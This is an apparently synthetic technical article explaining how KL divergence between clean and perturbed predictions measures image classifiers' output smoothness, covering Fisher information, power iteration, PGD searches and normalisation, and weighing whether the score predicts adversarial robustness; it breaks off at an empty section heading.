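# Measuring a classifier's output smoothness with KL divergence, and whether it predicts adversarial robustness

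## What is measured, and where the idea came from

A classifier's output smoothness is the degree to which its predicted probabilities stay the same when its input changes slightly. One way to measure it is to perturb an input slightly, run the classifier on both versions, and compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. A low value means the prediction barely changed. Machine-learning researchers began using this divergence in 2015 as a training penalty to reduce overfitting. Others later used it to gauge how well a model withstands adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered almost imperceptibly so that the model misclassifies them. Only experiments can establish whether models with a lower divergence withstand such attacks better.

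### From pixels to a divergence

A colour image in CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of this research, measures 32 pixels by 32. It is represented as a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colour channels at each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network turns this list into one score per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the manual of a software library for attacking and defending classifiers, describes these steps.

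Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and the logits for the photograph are 2.2 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, which form the predicted distribution. If each pixel value then changes by an amount too small to see, the cat logit might fall to 0.85 while the dog logit stays at 0. The new distribution would be about (0.7, 0.3). The label would still be "cat", but a fifth of the total probability would have moved to "dog".

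KL divergence puts a single number on that shift. For two distributions p and q over the same classes it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

that is, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each class, weighted by the probability in the first distribution and summed over the classes. With the clean prediction first, the cat photograph gives

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.3) ≈ 0.226 − 0.110 ≈ 0.116.

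KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Reversing a prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a divergence of about 1.76 nats. Individual terms of the sum can be negative, as the second is here, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The order of the two distributions matters in KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. From (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1) the sum is 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1), or about 0.154 nats, compared with about 0.116 nats in the other order. The results differ because the dog probability changes by a factor of three between the two predictions, and that ratio has a weight of 0.3 in this order but only 0.1 in the other. Work on smoothness usually puts the clean prediction first. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure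 in 1951, long before neural networks of this kind, to tell statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*.

A simpler measurement would be to perturb many inputs and count how often the label changes. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (2019) gives a plain definition, in which a classifier is robust if few inputs have a neighbour with a different label, and a generalised one that uses a divergence between predicted distributions, without specifying which divergence. The count would be zero for the cat photograph, and would still be zero if the cat probability had dropped to 0.51, although the KL divergence would then be about 0.35 nats, three times as large. Changing a pixel slightly almost never changes the label, so the count has no useful gradient. KL divergence changes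 continuously, so an optimiser can follow its gradient to look for a worse perturbation or to train the network. However, a KL value alone does not show whether the label changed, or whether it was right to begin with.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The paper showed that a deep network can classify an image correctly and still misclassify a nearly identical copy. It had seemed safe to assume that the network would classify both correctly, since an invisible change does not turn one object into another. Szegedy and colleagues used a simple optimisation procedure to find tiny perturbations that changed the label. In one display, they altered varied photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich.

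Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until it made no errors on its training images. Adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The KL measurement therefore has two versions, which can give very different results for the same model. The worst-case KL score is the largest divergence a search can find among the permitted perturbations of an input, averaged over inputs. The random-noise KL score is the average divergence over randomly drawn perturbations. For both scores, a lower value means the model's output is smoother.

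Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a perturbation. The l2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size allowed in a stated norm.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) relates the l-infinity norm to the precision of image files. A file with 8 bits per pixel value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Commonly used perturbation budgets are somewhat larger. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that allows 8/255 in the l-infinity norm or 0.5 in the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the l-infinity norm on ImageNet, a collection of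 larger photographs.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different perturbations. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity budget, but gives a perturbation of l2 length about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Shifting a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 budget, but is about sixteen times the l-infinity budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to find a damaging perturbation within a budget. It takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves back to the nearest point inside. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) also made PGD the core of adversarial training, which perturbs the training inputs to raise the current model's loss, updates the weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed inputs,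 and repeats. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on MNIST with a one-step attack, which needs less computation, and cut a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate against an iterative attack with full access to its weights.

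Figures of this last kind are robust accuracies, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every possible perturbation, but computing that exactly is intractable, as Croce and colleagues explain. Researchers therefore use an attack to get an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed on inputs where this one failed. Weak attacks therefore overstate robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to reduce this problem. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, a third that minimises the size of the perturbation, and a fourth that only queries the model and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy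 than the original papers had reported in all but two cases; for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The evidence that a smoothness score predicts robustness therefore depends on the strength of the attack used to measure robustness, and a comparison that uses only PGD deserves some suspicion.

Even good models lose a lot of accuracy under attack. The top CIFAR-10 model on the 2021 version of the RobustBench leaderboard was 92.2% accurate on clean images and 66.6% accurate on images attacked within the l-infinity budget.

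### Other things called smoothness

Researchers use "smoothness" for at least two other properties, and results about those properties do not apply to the stability of predictions under input changes.

One is the flatness of the loss as the weights change. After training, a network sits at a low point of its loss function, and researchers have long connected a wide, flat low point with good performance on new data. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, plotted how the loss of one ResNet, a common type of image network, changed as they varied its weights and then its input image. The loss surface had a flat minimum when they varied the weights but was jagged when they varied the image, so a model can have a flat minimum in its weights and still be very sensitive to changes in its input pixels.

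The other is randomised smoothing, a defence rather than a measurement. It builds a new classifier by running the original on many noisy copies of an input and averaging the predictions or taking a vote. One can then prove, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation below a certain size changes the new classifier's label. Croce and Hein count it among the provable defences, though they judged in 2020 that these were not yet competitive with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed.

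Papers sometimes use similar names for different measures. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), on defending jointly trained models against tampering, introduces a "randomized smoothing KL divergence". The metric adds Gaussian noise to a network's internal features and averages the KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions. This is a random-noise KL score applied to features instead of pixels, and it doesn't produce a smoothed classifier. Nicolae and colleagues measure a model's "smoothness" as the average length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This measures sensitivity to input changes, but it needs the correct labels and tracks the loss rather than the whole predicted distribution.

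### Local distributional smoothness

The worst-case KL score goes back to Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. Their concern was overfitting, where a network fits its training examples and does poorly on new ones, and they started from the common experience that good models have outputs that vary smoothly with their inputs. They defined the local distributional smoothness (LDS) of a model at an input x as

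LDS(x) = − max KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r) ), over all r with l2 norm at most ε,

where p(y|x) is the predicted distribution for x and r is the perturbation. Because of the minus sign, LDS is at most zero, and values closer to zero mean a smoother model. In the extended version of the work, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, dropped the minus sign but kept the name, so there a low LDS is the smooth one. Averaged over inputs, the 2017 quantity is the worst-case KL score.

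The formula does not use the correct label. The adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues looks for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the true class, so it works only on labelled data. Miyato and colleagues instead looked for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from the model's own prediction on the clean input. Their method adds average LDS to the training objective and is called virtual adversarial training because the clean prediction serves as a "virtual" label. The penalty can therefore use unlabelled images too. On MNIST with 100 labelled digits, a plain network had a test error of 21.98%, while virtual adversarial training, which could also use tens of thousands of unlabelled digits, had an error of 2.33%. With all the labels available, the error fell from 1.11% to 0.64%, while a variant that perturbed inputs in random directions reached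 0.84%. These error rates on clean test images are good evidence that the penalty reduces overfitting, but they do not measure resistance to attack.

Miyato and colleagues also warned that a good LDS value can be misleading. In their experiments on small synthetic datasets, average LDS was nearly perfect at the start of training, because an untrained network assigns almost the same probabilities to every input. Dropout or a strong penalty on large weights can also produce a good value by making the model's output vary less across all inputs, but this reduces accuracy.

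A few years later, Yu and colleagues turned the penalty into a measurement. They computed the largest KL divergence within a perturbation budget for models that others had already trained, and proposed its reciprocal as a robustness metric. They argued that accuracy under attack depends too much on the details of the attack. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) pose the same maximisation and approximate its solution for small perturbations. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text, presuming that a model whose output distribution hardly changes under perturbation is less likely to produce undesirable content, but adds that the connection "is not a strict mathematical dependence".

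For image classifiers, the corresponding hypothesis is that trained models with lower KL scores have higher robust accuracy. This is plausible because when a model's probabilities barely change, its predicted class will rarely change. But the KL score compares the model's prediction on a perturbed image with its prediction on the clean image, while robust accuracy compares it with the true label. A classifier that gave every image the same probabilities, with "cat" slightly ahead, would have a KL score of zero but a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

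## How far predictions move under a small perturbation, and how the worst one is found

For very small perturbations, a short formula gives the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. The usual methods for finding the worst perturbation are based on this formula, which also explains why random noise changes a prediction so much less than a well-chosen perturbation of the same length.

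### A quadratic formula

Write δ for the perturbation, a list with one entry per pixel value, and D(δ) for the divergence KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + δ) ). With no perturbation the two predictions are identical, so D(0) = 0, the lowest value a KL divergence can take. A smooth function is flat at its lowest point, so the gradient of D is zero at δ = 0. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by adding up successive powers of the distance from it. Here the constant and linear terms drop out, and the first term left is quadratic:

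D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, a table of numbers with one row and one column per pixel value. The expression δᵀFδ multiplies each entry of F by the two matching entries of δ and adds up the results. According to *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (Martin and Elster, 2019), the error in this quadratic approximation shrinks like ε³ for a perturbation of length ε, faster than the quadratic term. Halving a small perturbation therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

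The entries of F are the second derivatives of D at δ = 0. Only the part −Σ pₖ ln pₖ(x + δ) depends on δ, and differentiating it twice gives two sums. One contains the second derivatives of all the class probabilities, and it is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The other is

F = Σ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k on the clean input and gₖ is the gradient of ln pₖ with respect to the pixel values. Most deep-learning work takes Fisher information with respect to a network's weights, as Shi, Liao and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Adversarial Behavior of DNNs by Disentangling Non-Robust and Robust Components*. Here the weights stay fixed and the input varies.

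The softmax function gives F a more useful form. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a table with one row per class, in which each row is the gradient of that class's logit. Since ln pₖ is the logit of class k minus a term common to all classes, gₖ equals row k of J minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. Substituting this into the sum gives

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where diag(p) has the class probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the same result as a variance. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the logits by the amounts in Jδ, and δᵀFδ is the variance of those amounts when each class counts in proportion to its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be, because softmax then returns the same probabilities. A large change to the logit of a class with almost no probability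 also adds very little.

The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ maps any vector with equal entries to zero, so for K classes its rank is at most K − 1, and so is the rank of F. (Zhang, Li and colleagues give the slightly looser limit K.) On CIFAR-10, F is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, but at most nine independent directions affect the quadratic term, which is zero along the remaining 3,063 or more.

An eigenvector of F is a direction that multiplication by F stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The eigenvalues of F are never negative. Among perturbations of l2 length ε, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, moves the prediction most:

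max D(δ) ≈ ½ ε²λ₁.

The largest eigenvalue thus measures how sensitive the prediction is to the worst small perturbation of a given input, and its eigenvector gives that perturbation's direction. Suzuki and Sato (2020) point out in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* that the worst perturbation always uses the whole budget ε. The score grows with the square of the budget, so doubling the budget quadruples the score, and scores at different budgets are not directly comparable. For virtual adversarial training, Miyato and colleagues show that when ε is small, the penalty's strength depends only on ε² times its weight in the training objective, so a user can tune one and fix the other.

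As Martin and Elster warn, computing all of F soon becomes intractable as the input grows. For problems with few classes, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, replace F with a K × K matrix whose entry in row i and column j is √(pᵢpⱼ) gᵢᵀgⱼ. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as F, and one further multiplication turns its leading eigenvector into that of F. For CIFAR-10, the matrix is 10 × 10 and requires one gradient per class. F's leading eigenvector maximizes the quadratic term under an l2 budget. For an l-infinity budget, Wei and colleagues change every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of the eigenvector. With two classes this gives the exact maximum of the quadratic term, but with more classes a different pattern of signs may give a larger value.

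Shi and colleagues tracked the Frobenius norm of F, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, while they trained VGG13, an image network, on CIFAR-10. They chose this norm because they thought the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, would take too much computation. F has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues here, so the norm lies between λ₁ and 3λ₁ and is a fair substitute. Averaged over test images, the norm rose steeply as accuracy improved, but far less under adversarial training.

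### A worked example with two classes

Suppose that the cat photograph goes through a linear classifier, in which the cat logit minus the dog logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Let the list of weights, w, have length 4, and let the cat probability be 0.9. With two classes, F reduces to p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is 0.9 × 0.1 × 4² = 1.44, and the eigenvector points along w. For a step of length 0.1 the formula gives

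½ × 0.1² × 1.44 = 0.0072 nats.

A step along −w moves the input toward the decision boundary, where the two classes have equal probability. It lowers the cat probability to 0.858, and the exact divergence is about 0.0080 nats. A step along +w raises the cat probability to 0.931, with a divergence of about 0.0065 nats. The table also includes a step of 0.5, the l2 budget that RobustBench uses on CIFAR-10.

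| Step length | Quadratic formula | Exact, towards the boundary | Exact, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0072 | 0.0080 | 0.0065 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

For a step of 0.5, the formula is no longer a good approximation. The step towards the boundary lowers the cat probability to 0.55, almost enough to change the label, and moves the prediction more than two and a half times as far as the opposite step.

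The formula gives one value for both directions because reversing the sign of δ leaves δᵀFδ unchanged. An eigenvector therefore defines a line and not a direction, as Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) note in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, traced the difference to the next term of the Taylor expansion, which contains the cube of the step and so changes sign with it. For a linear two-class model whose larger probability is p, the divergence towards the boundary exceeds the divergence away from it by about

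⅓ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) ε³‖w‖³,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the example this comes to 0.0015, which matches the gap between the exact values. The expression is positive whenever p is above one half, so for small steps the worst perturbation of a linear model always heads for the boundary.

The result is weaker for deep networks. Kim and colleagues extend it to two-class networks built from linear pieces, but only for inputs from which a straight path along the gradient reaches the boundary. Where the class probabilities fluctuate locally, the perturbation with the highest divergence can point away from the boundary, so it is not always the one that comes closest to changing the label. When they perturbed MNIST digits this way, the results looked like mixtures of two digits for a classifier trained with the virtual adversarial penalty, and much like the originals for one trained without it.

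The divergence in this example also depends strongly on confidence. With the same weights and the same step of 0.1, a cat probability of 0.99 would lower the formula's value from 0.0072 to 0.0008, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches one.

### Searching by power iteration

Miyato and colleagues find the leading eigenvector by power iteration, which never needs F itself. Any starting direction is a mixture of eigenvectors. Multiplying it by F scales each part of the mixture by its eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue gains on the others every time. The search runs as follows:

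1. Draw a random direction d and scale it to length 1.
2. Add ξd to the image, where ξ is a tiny number (10⁻⁶ in the 2017 experiments), and run the network on the result.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the clean prediction, and use backpropagation to get its gradient with respect to the perturbation.
4. Divide this gradient by its own length, so that it has length 1 again, and let it replace d.
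5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 if desired. Then multiply d by ε, add it to the image and compute the divergence there.

The gradient in step 3 replaces multiplication by F, using the method of finite differences. For a quadratic function, the gradient at ξd minus the gradient at zero equals ξFd. The gradient at zero is itself zero, so one backward pass through the network is enough. Step 4 rescales the result to length 1 for the next round, which removes the factor ξ. The raw gradient is only about ξλ₁ long, so without rescaling, the second probe would lie around a million times closer to the clean image than the first, and rounding errors would swamp it.

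One round is often enough. When Miyato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, one, two and four rounds gave test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%. They inferred that λ₁ was much larger than the second eigenvalue in their networks, and warned that other models and datasets might need more rounds. The low rank of F also helps, because almost all of a random direction in 3,072 dimensions lies outside the nine that matter, and a single multiplication by F removes that part completely. It is more practical to use extra rounds when measuring smoothness than when training. In their 2015 experiments on synthetic data, Miyato and colleagues trained with one round but evaluated smoothness with five.

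Power iteration finds a direction whose sign is random, so Kim and colleagues compute the divergence for both the perturbation and its negative and keep the larger value. This requires one more run of the network.

The same search works for changes other than adding δ to the pixels. Suzuki and Sato apply it to shifts, distortions and colour changes, searching over the transformation's settings instead of δ. The transformation must be differentiable with respect to its settings, and some choice of settings must leave the image unchanged. The divergence is then zero at that choice and quadratic around it, as before.

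The method finds the best direction close to the clean image and then follows it in a straight line for the whole budget. This is a weakness because the worst perturbation at larger budgets may lie in a different direction.

### Searching with PGD

PGD avoids this problem by recomputing the gradient as it moves. It usually raises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. To search for the worst-case KL score, one replaces that loss with the divergence from the clean prediction. With an l-infinity budget, each step moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, then trims any total change larger than ε back to ε. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, generates its perturbations by maximising this divergence, as described in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

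A search on the KL divergence needs a random start because the divergence has a gradient of exactly zero at the clean image, so a search started there would never move. The cross-entropy loss normally has a non-zero gradient there, because the predicted probability of the true class is below one and can still go up or down. A very small displacement is enough. Wei and colleagues start their iterative attack from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a thirtieth of their l-infinity budget of 8/255. The search can end at a local maximum, so it is sensible to repeat it from several random starts and keep the largest divergence. The result is still only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a poor search makes a model look smoother than it is.

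When a prediction is confident and correct, it matters little whether the search maximises divergence from the clean prediction or from the true label. The clean prediction is then almost the same as the label, so the two divergences are close, an approximation that Shi and colleagues use. The objectives differ on uncertain or misclassified images. If the model classifies a dog as a cat, maximising the KL divergence from the clean prediction moves the output away from "cat", possibly towards the right answer.

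Wei and colleagues argue that the usual objective is too narrow because it only lowers the probability of the true class. It often produces what they call pseudo-attacks, which raise the loss without changing the predicted label. Their iterative attack maximises the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence. Adding the divergence makes the search sensitive to the other classes, but pseudo-attacks are still possible because the divergence can be large even when the label stays the same.

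To isolate the effect of the search, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same loss, one on perturbations from ordinary PGD and the other on perturbations from PGD on the KL divergence. The network trained with the KL search was more accurate on clean images (87.55% against 83.83%) but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (44.77% against 46.34%). They conclude that the KL search is more effective, but they base this on a composite score that also counts clean accuracy and training time.

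### Random noise against the worst case

A random-noise KL score needs no search and no gradients, only repeated runs of the model. The quadratic formula shows how it relates to the worst case. For a random direction u of length 1, with all directions equally likely, the average of uᵀFu is

trace(F) / d,

where d is now the number of pixel values and the trace of F is the sum of its eigenvalues. A random direction spreads its length evenly, on average, over all d dimensions, and so picks up only a share 1/d of each eigenvalue. With ten classes there are at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, none larger than λ₁, so the trace is at most 9λ₁. On CIFAR-10, random noise therefore yields on average at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the quadratic value of the worst perturbation of equal length. If a single eigenvalue dominates, the share falls to 0.03%. To match the worst perturbation on average,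 random noise would have to be between 18 and 55 times as long. The limit is looser with more classes: on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, it is 99/3,072, or about 3%.

Drawing many random directions and keeping the best one still underestimates how far predictions can move. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that the probability of a random direction lining up with the leading eigenvector to any given degree falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their estimates of λ₁ for a ResNet-18 using this method were about 230 times too low on CIFAR-100 and over 1,000 times too low on medical images.

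When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value, the average divergence is about ½σ² trace(F). Zhang, Li and colleagues use λ₁ instead of the trace, which can understate the average by a factor of up to nine when there are ten classes.

A high random-noise score proves that a model is not smooth, because a maximum is never below an average. The worst case can still be large when the score is low, since on CIFAR-10 the worst perturbation of the same small length has a quadratic value between 341 and 3,072 times the random-noise average. Those limits are only a factor of nine apart, so for very small perturbations, if one model's carefully averaged random-noise score is more than nine times another's, its worst-case score must be higher too. With a smaller ratio, the worst-case order could be reversed.

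This guarantee no longer holds at the perturbation sizes that attacks use, because the quadratic formula becomes inaccurate for the worst perturbation at a much smaller size than for random noise. Suppose the linear cat classifier spreads its weights evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, and each value may change by up to 0.03. Noise drawn uniformly from this range produces an average divergence of about 0.0002 nats, and it would change the label only if it shifted the logits by more than 30 times its typical effect. An attacker who chooses the sign of every change can lower the cat probability from 0.9 to about 0.01, for a divergence of 3.7 nats.

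The difference between random and worst-case perturbations also matters in training. Miyato and colleagues note that, for small perturbations, a penalty on random noise acts on the sum of the eigenvalues, whereas a penalty on the worst perturbation acts on the largest eigenvalue. Random perturbations also make the training signal noisier, with a relative spread up to three times as large on MNIST. To separate the two effects, they averaged nine random perturbations per update, which evened out the noise at the start of training, and used the random penalty's best-performing weight. The random penalty still performed worse, so a steadier signal alone does not explain the advantage of the worst-case penalty.

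### Probabilistic robustness

For an input x with true label y, probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model still outputs y for x + δ, where δ is drawn from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise within a budget. It is the label-based counterpart of the random-noise KL score. Its advocates argue that a worst-case measure is stricter than necessary for the many applications that only need failures to be rare.

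*PRBench* compares training methods by this measure across 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. The table gives its results for three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly when clean, while the clean accuracy and AutoAttack columns count all test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Still correct, uniform noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, uniform noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
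|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

At a noise level of 0.03, close to the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, the three networks are within two percentage points of each other. Under AutoAttack, the standard and noise-trained networks fail on every image. Training with noise cut failures under noise by more than half but didn't help against the attack, while adversarial training helped with both. Louder noise separates the networks more clearly, but the noise-trained network still looks much better than the standard one, even though they do equally badly under AutoAttack. In most of their comparisons, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that adversarial training gives robustness to random noise with almost no extra effort, but that robustness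 to random noise does not bring adversarial robustness.

They also tested a method that draws several random perturbations per image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. The resulting network was 33.45% accurate against 20 steps of PGD but 0% accurate under AutoAttack.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train directly for probabilistic robustness. They generate adversarial examples and give less weight to those with the highest loss, so that the network does not use its capacity on extreme cases. They derive the method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that contains a KL divergence, but this divergence compares two distributions over images rather than two predicted distributions. The bound amounts to an argument about averages. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the true class has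 at most half of the probability. If the average loss under noise is small, only a small share of perturbations can cause misclassification.

The same argument applies to the random-noise KL score. In the cat example, the prediction has to move from (0.9, 0.1) to at least (0.5, 0.5) before the label changes, which is a divergence of 0.37 nats. The average divergence is 0.0002 nats, so at most about 0.06% of the random perturbations can change the label.

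## Making scores comparable: the size of the perturbation and what to divide by

KL scores measured at different perturbation sizes are not directly comparable. Researchers deal with this either by rescaling every perturbation to the same length before running the model on it, or by dividing the measured change by the perturbation's length afterwards. They call both methods "normalisation".

Miyato and colleagues set the perturbation's size before computing the score, by multiplying a direction of length 1 by the budget ε. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, divide by the perturbation's length afterwards. If all perturbations have length ε, dividing by ε multiplies every score by the same constant and leaves the order of the models unchanged, so division matters only when lengths differ between images, budgets or studies. Yu and colleagues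 use "normalisation" to mean rescaling the logits, which is unrelated to the perturbation's size.

The table lists the common variants. D(δ) is again the KL divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction after a perturbation δ, and f(x) is the model's list of outputs for the image x.

| Measure | Formula | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| KL at a fixed budget | max D(δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | The largest allowed perturbation |
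| Local Lipschitz ratio | max ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖₁ / ‖δ‖∞ over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | The unit of input change; for small steps the value does not depend on length |
| KL divided by length | D(δ) / ‖δ‖ | Nothing, for small steps |
| KL divided by squared length | D(δ) / ‖δ‖² | For small steps in one direction, the value whatever the length |
| Relative size | ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖ | The perturbation as a share of the image's own norm |
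| Distortion per pixel | ‖δ‖₂ / number of pixels | The l2 length allotted to each pixel |

Relative size and distortion per pixel describe only the perturbation. Researchers use them to set a budget or to report how large a perturbation an attack needed to change the label. When they are used to report the perturbation needed, a higher value means a more robust model.

### Dividing KL by length

Dividing the divergence by the length of the perturbation does not remove the effect of size. In the earlier example of a linear cat classifier, the quadratic formula gave KL = 0.72 × length², so a step of 0.1 has a divergence of 0.0072 and a step of 0.2 has 0.0288. Dividing by length gives 0.072 and 0.144, which makes the same model look half as smooth when the step doubles. Dividing by squared length gives 0.72 for both steps.

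Dividing by squared length works only where the quadratic formula is accurate. The next table gives exact values for the same classifier as the input moves towards and past the decision boundary. Lengths are in the l2 norm, and the last column divides the l1 change in the probabilities (the sum of the absolute changes) by length.

| Step length | KL | KL / length | KL / length² | l1 change / length |
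|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0080 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 4.90 | 2.45 | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 15.70 | 3.14 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

As the step gets longer, KL divided by squared length first rises and then falls. Once the step takes the input far past the boundary, the cat probability shrinks exponentially and its logarithm changes in proportion to the step length. The divergence then grows by about 3.6 nats per unit of length, so dividing by length works better, and dividing by squared length pushes the score towards zero. Attack budgets often fall between this range and the range of small steps, where KL grows with squared length, so neither division gives a constant score.

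Division also can't settle which of two models is smoother, because the order can depend on the budget, and dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change that order. For example, a second linear classifier with a cat probability of 0.99 and weights of length 8 is more confident than the first and twice as steep. At a step of 0.1 its divergence is 0.0042 nats, about half that of the first classifier, but at a step of 1 it is 3.35 nats, more than twice as much. It is therefore better to measure at several budgets and report each result.

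### The local Lipschitz ratio

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. It is locally Lipschitz if this holds near a given input. Yang and colleagues estimate the constant for a trained network by averaging, over n images,

(1/n) Σ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖∞,

where xᵢ′ ranges over all inputs within the l-infinity budget ε of the image xᵢ. A lower average means a smoother model. For small steps the numerator grows in proportion to length, unlike KL divergence, so a single division by length is the right correction.

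The search follows the gradient of the ratio for ten steps of ε/5. It can find a different perturbation than a search on the output change alone, because the ratio may be highest well inside the budget. For the linear cat classifier, with l2 length as the divisor, the ratio peaks at a step of about 0.8 and then declines, since the l1 distance between two probability distributions cannot exceed 2. The ratio is zero divided by zero at the clean image, so this search must also start slightly away from it.

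The ratio still depends on ε. A larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the true maximum can only stay the same or rise. The ratio also does not put datasets on a common scale. Yang and colleagues used budgets of 0.1 on MNIST, 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes. Networks with ordinary training scored 67.25 (the smaller of two MNIST networks), 425.71 and 32,228.51 respectively. The best of ten training methods on Restricted ImageNet scored about 201, which would have been worse than all but one of the scores on CIFAR-10.

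It also matters whether f gives logits or probabilities. With probabilities, the ratio at the edge of the CIFAR-10 budget could not exceed 2/0.031, or about 65, so an average of 425.71 must come from logits or from perturbations much smaller than the budget. On Restricted ImageNet, probabilities could produce the reported average only if the search settled on perturbations no larger than about an eightieth of the budget for at least some images. Logits, unlike probabilities, have an arbitrary scale, so a ratio computed from them needs a separate correction.

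### Dividing by the size of the image

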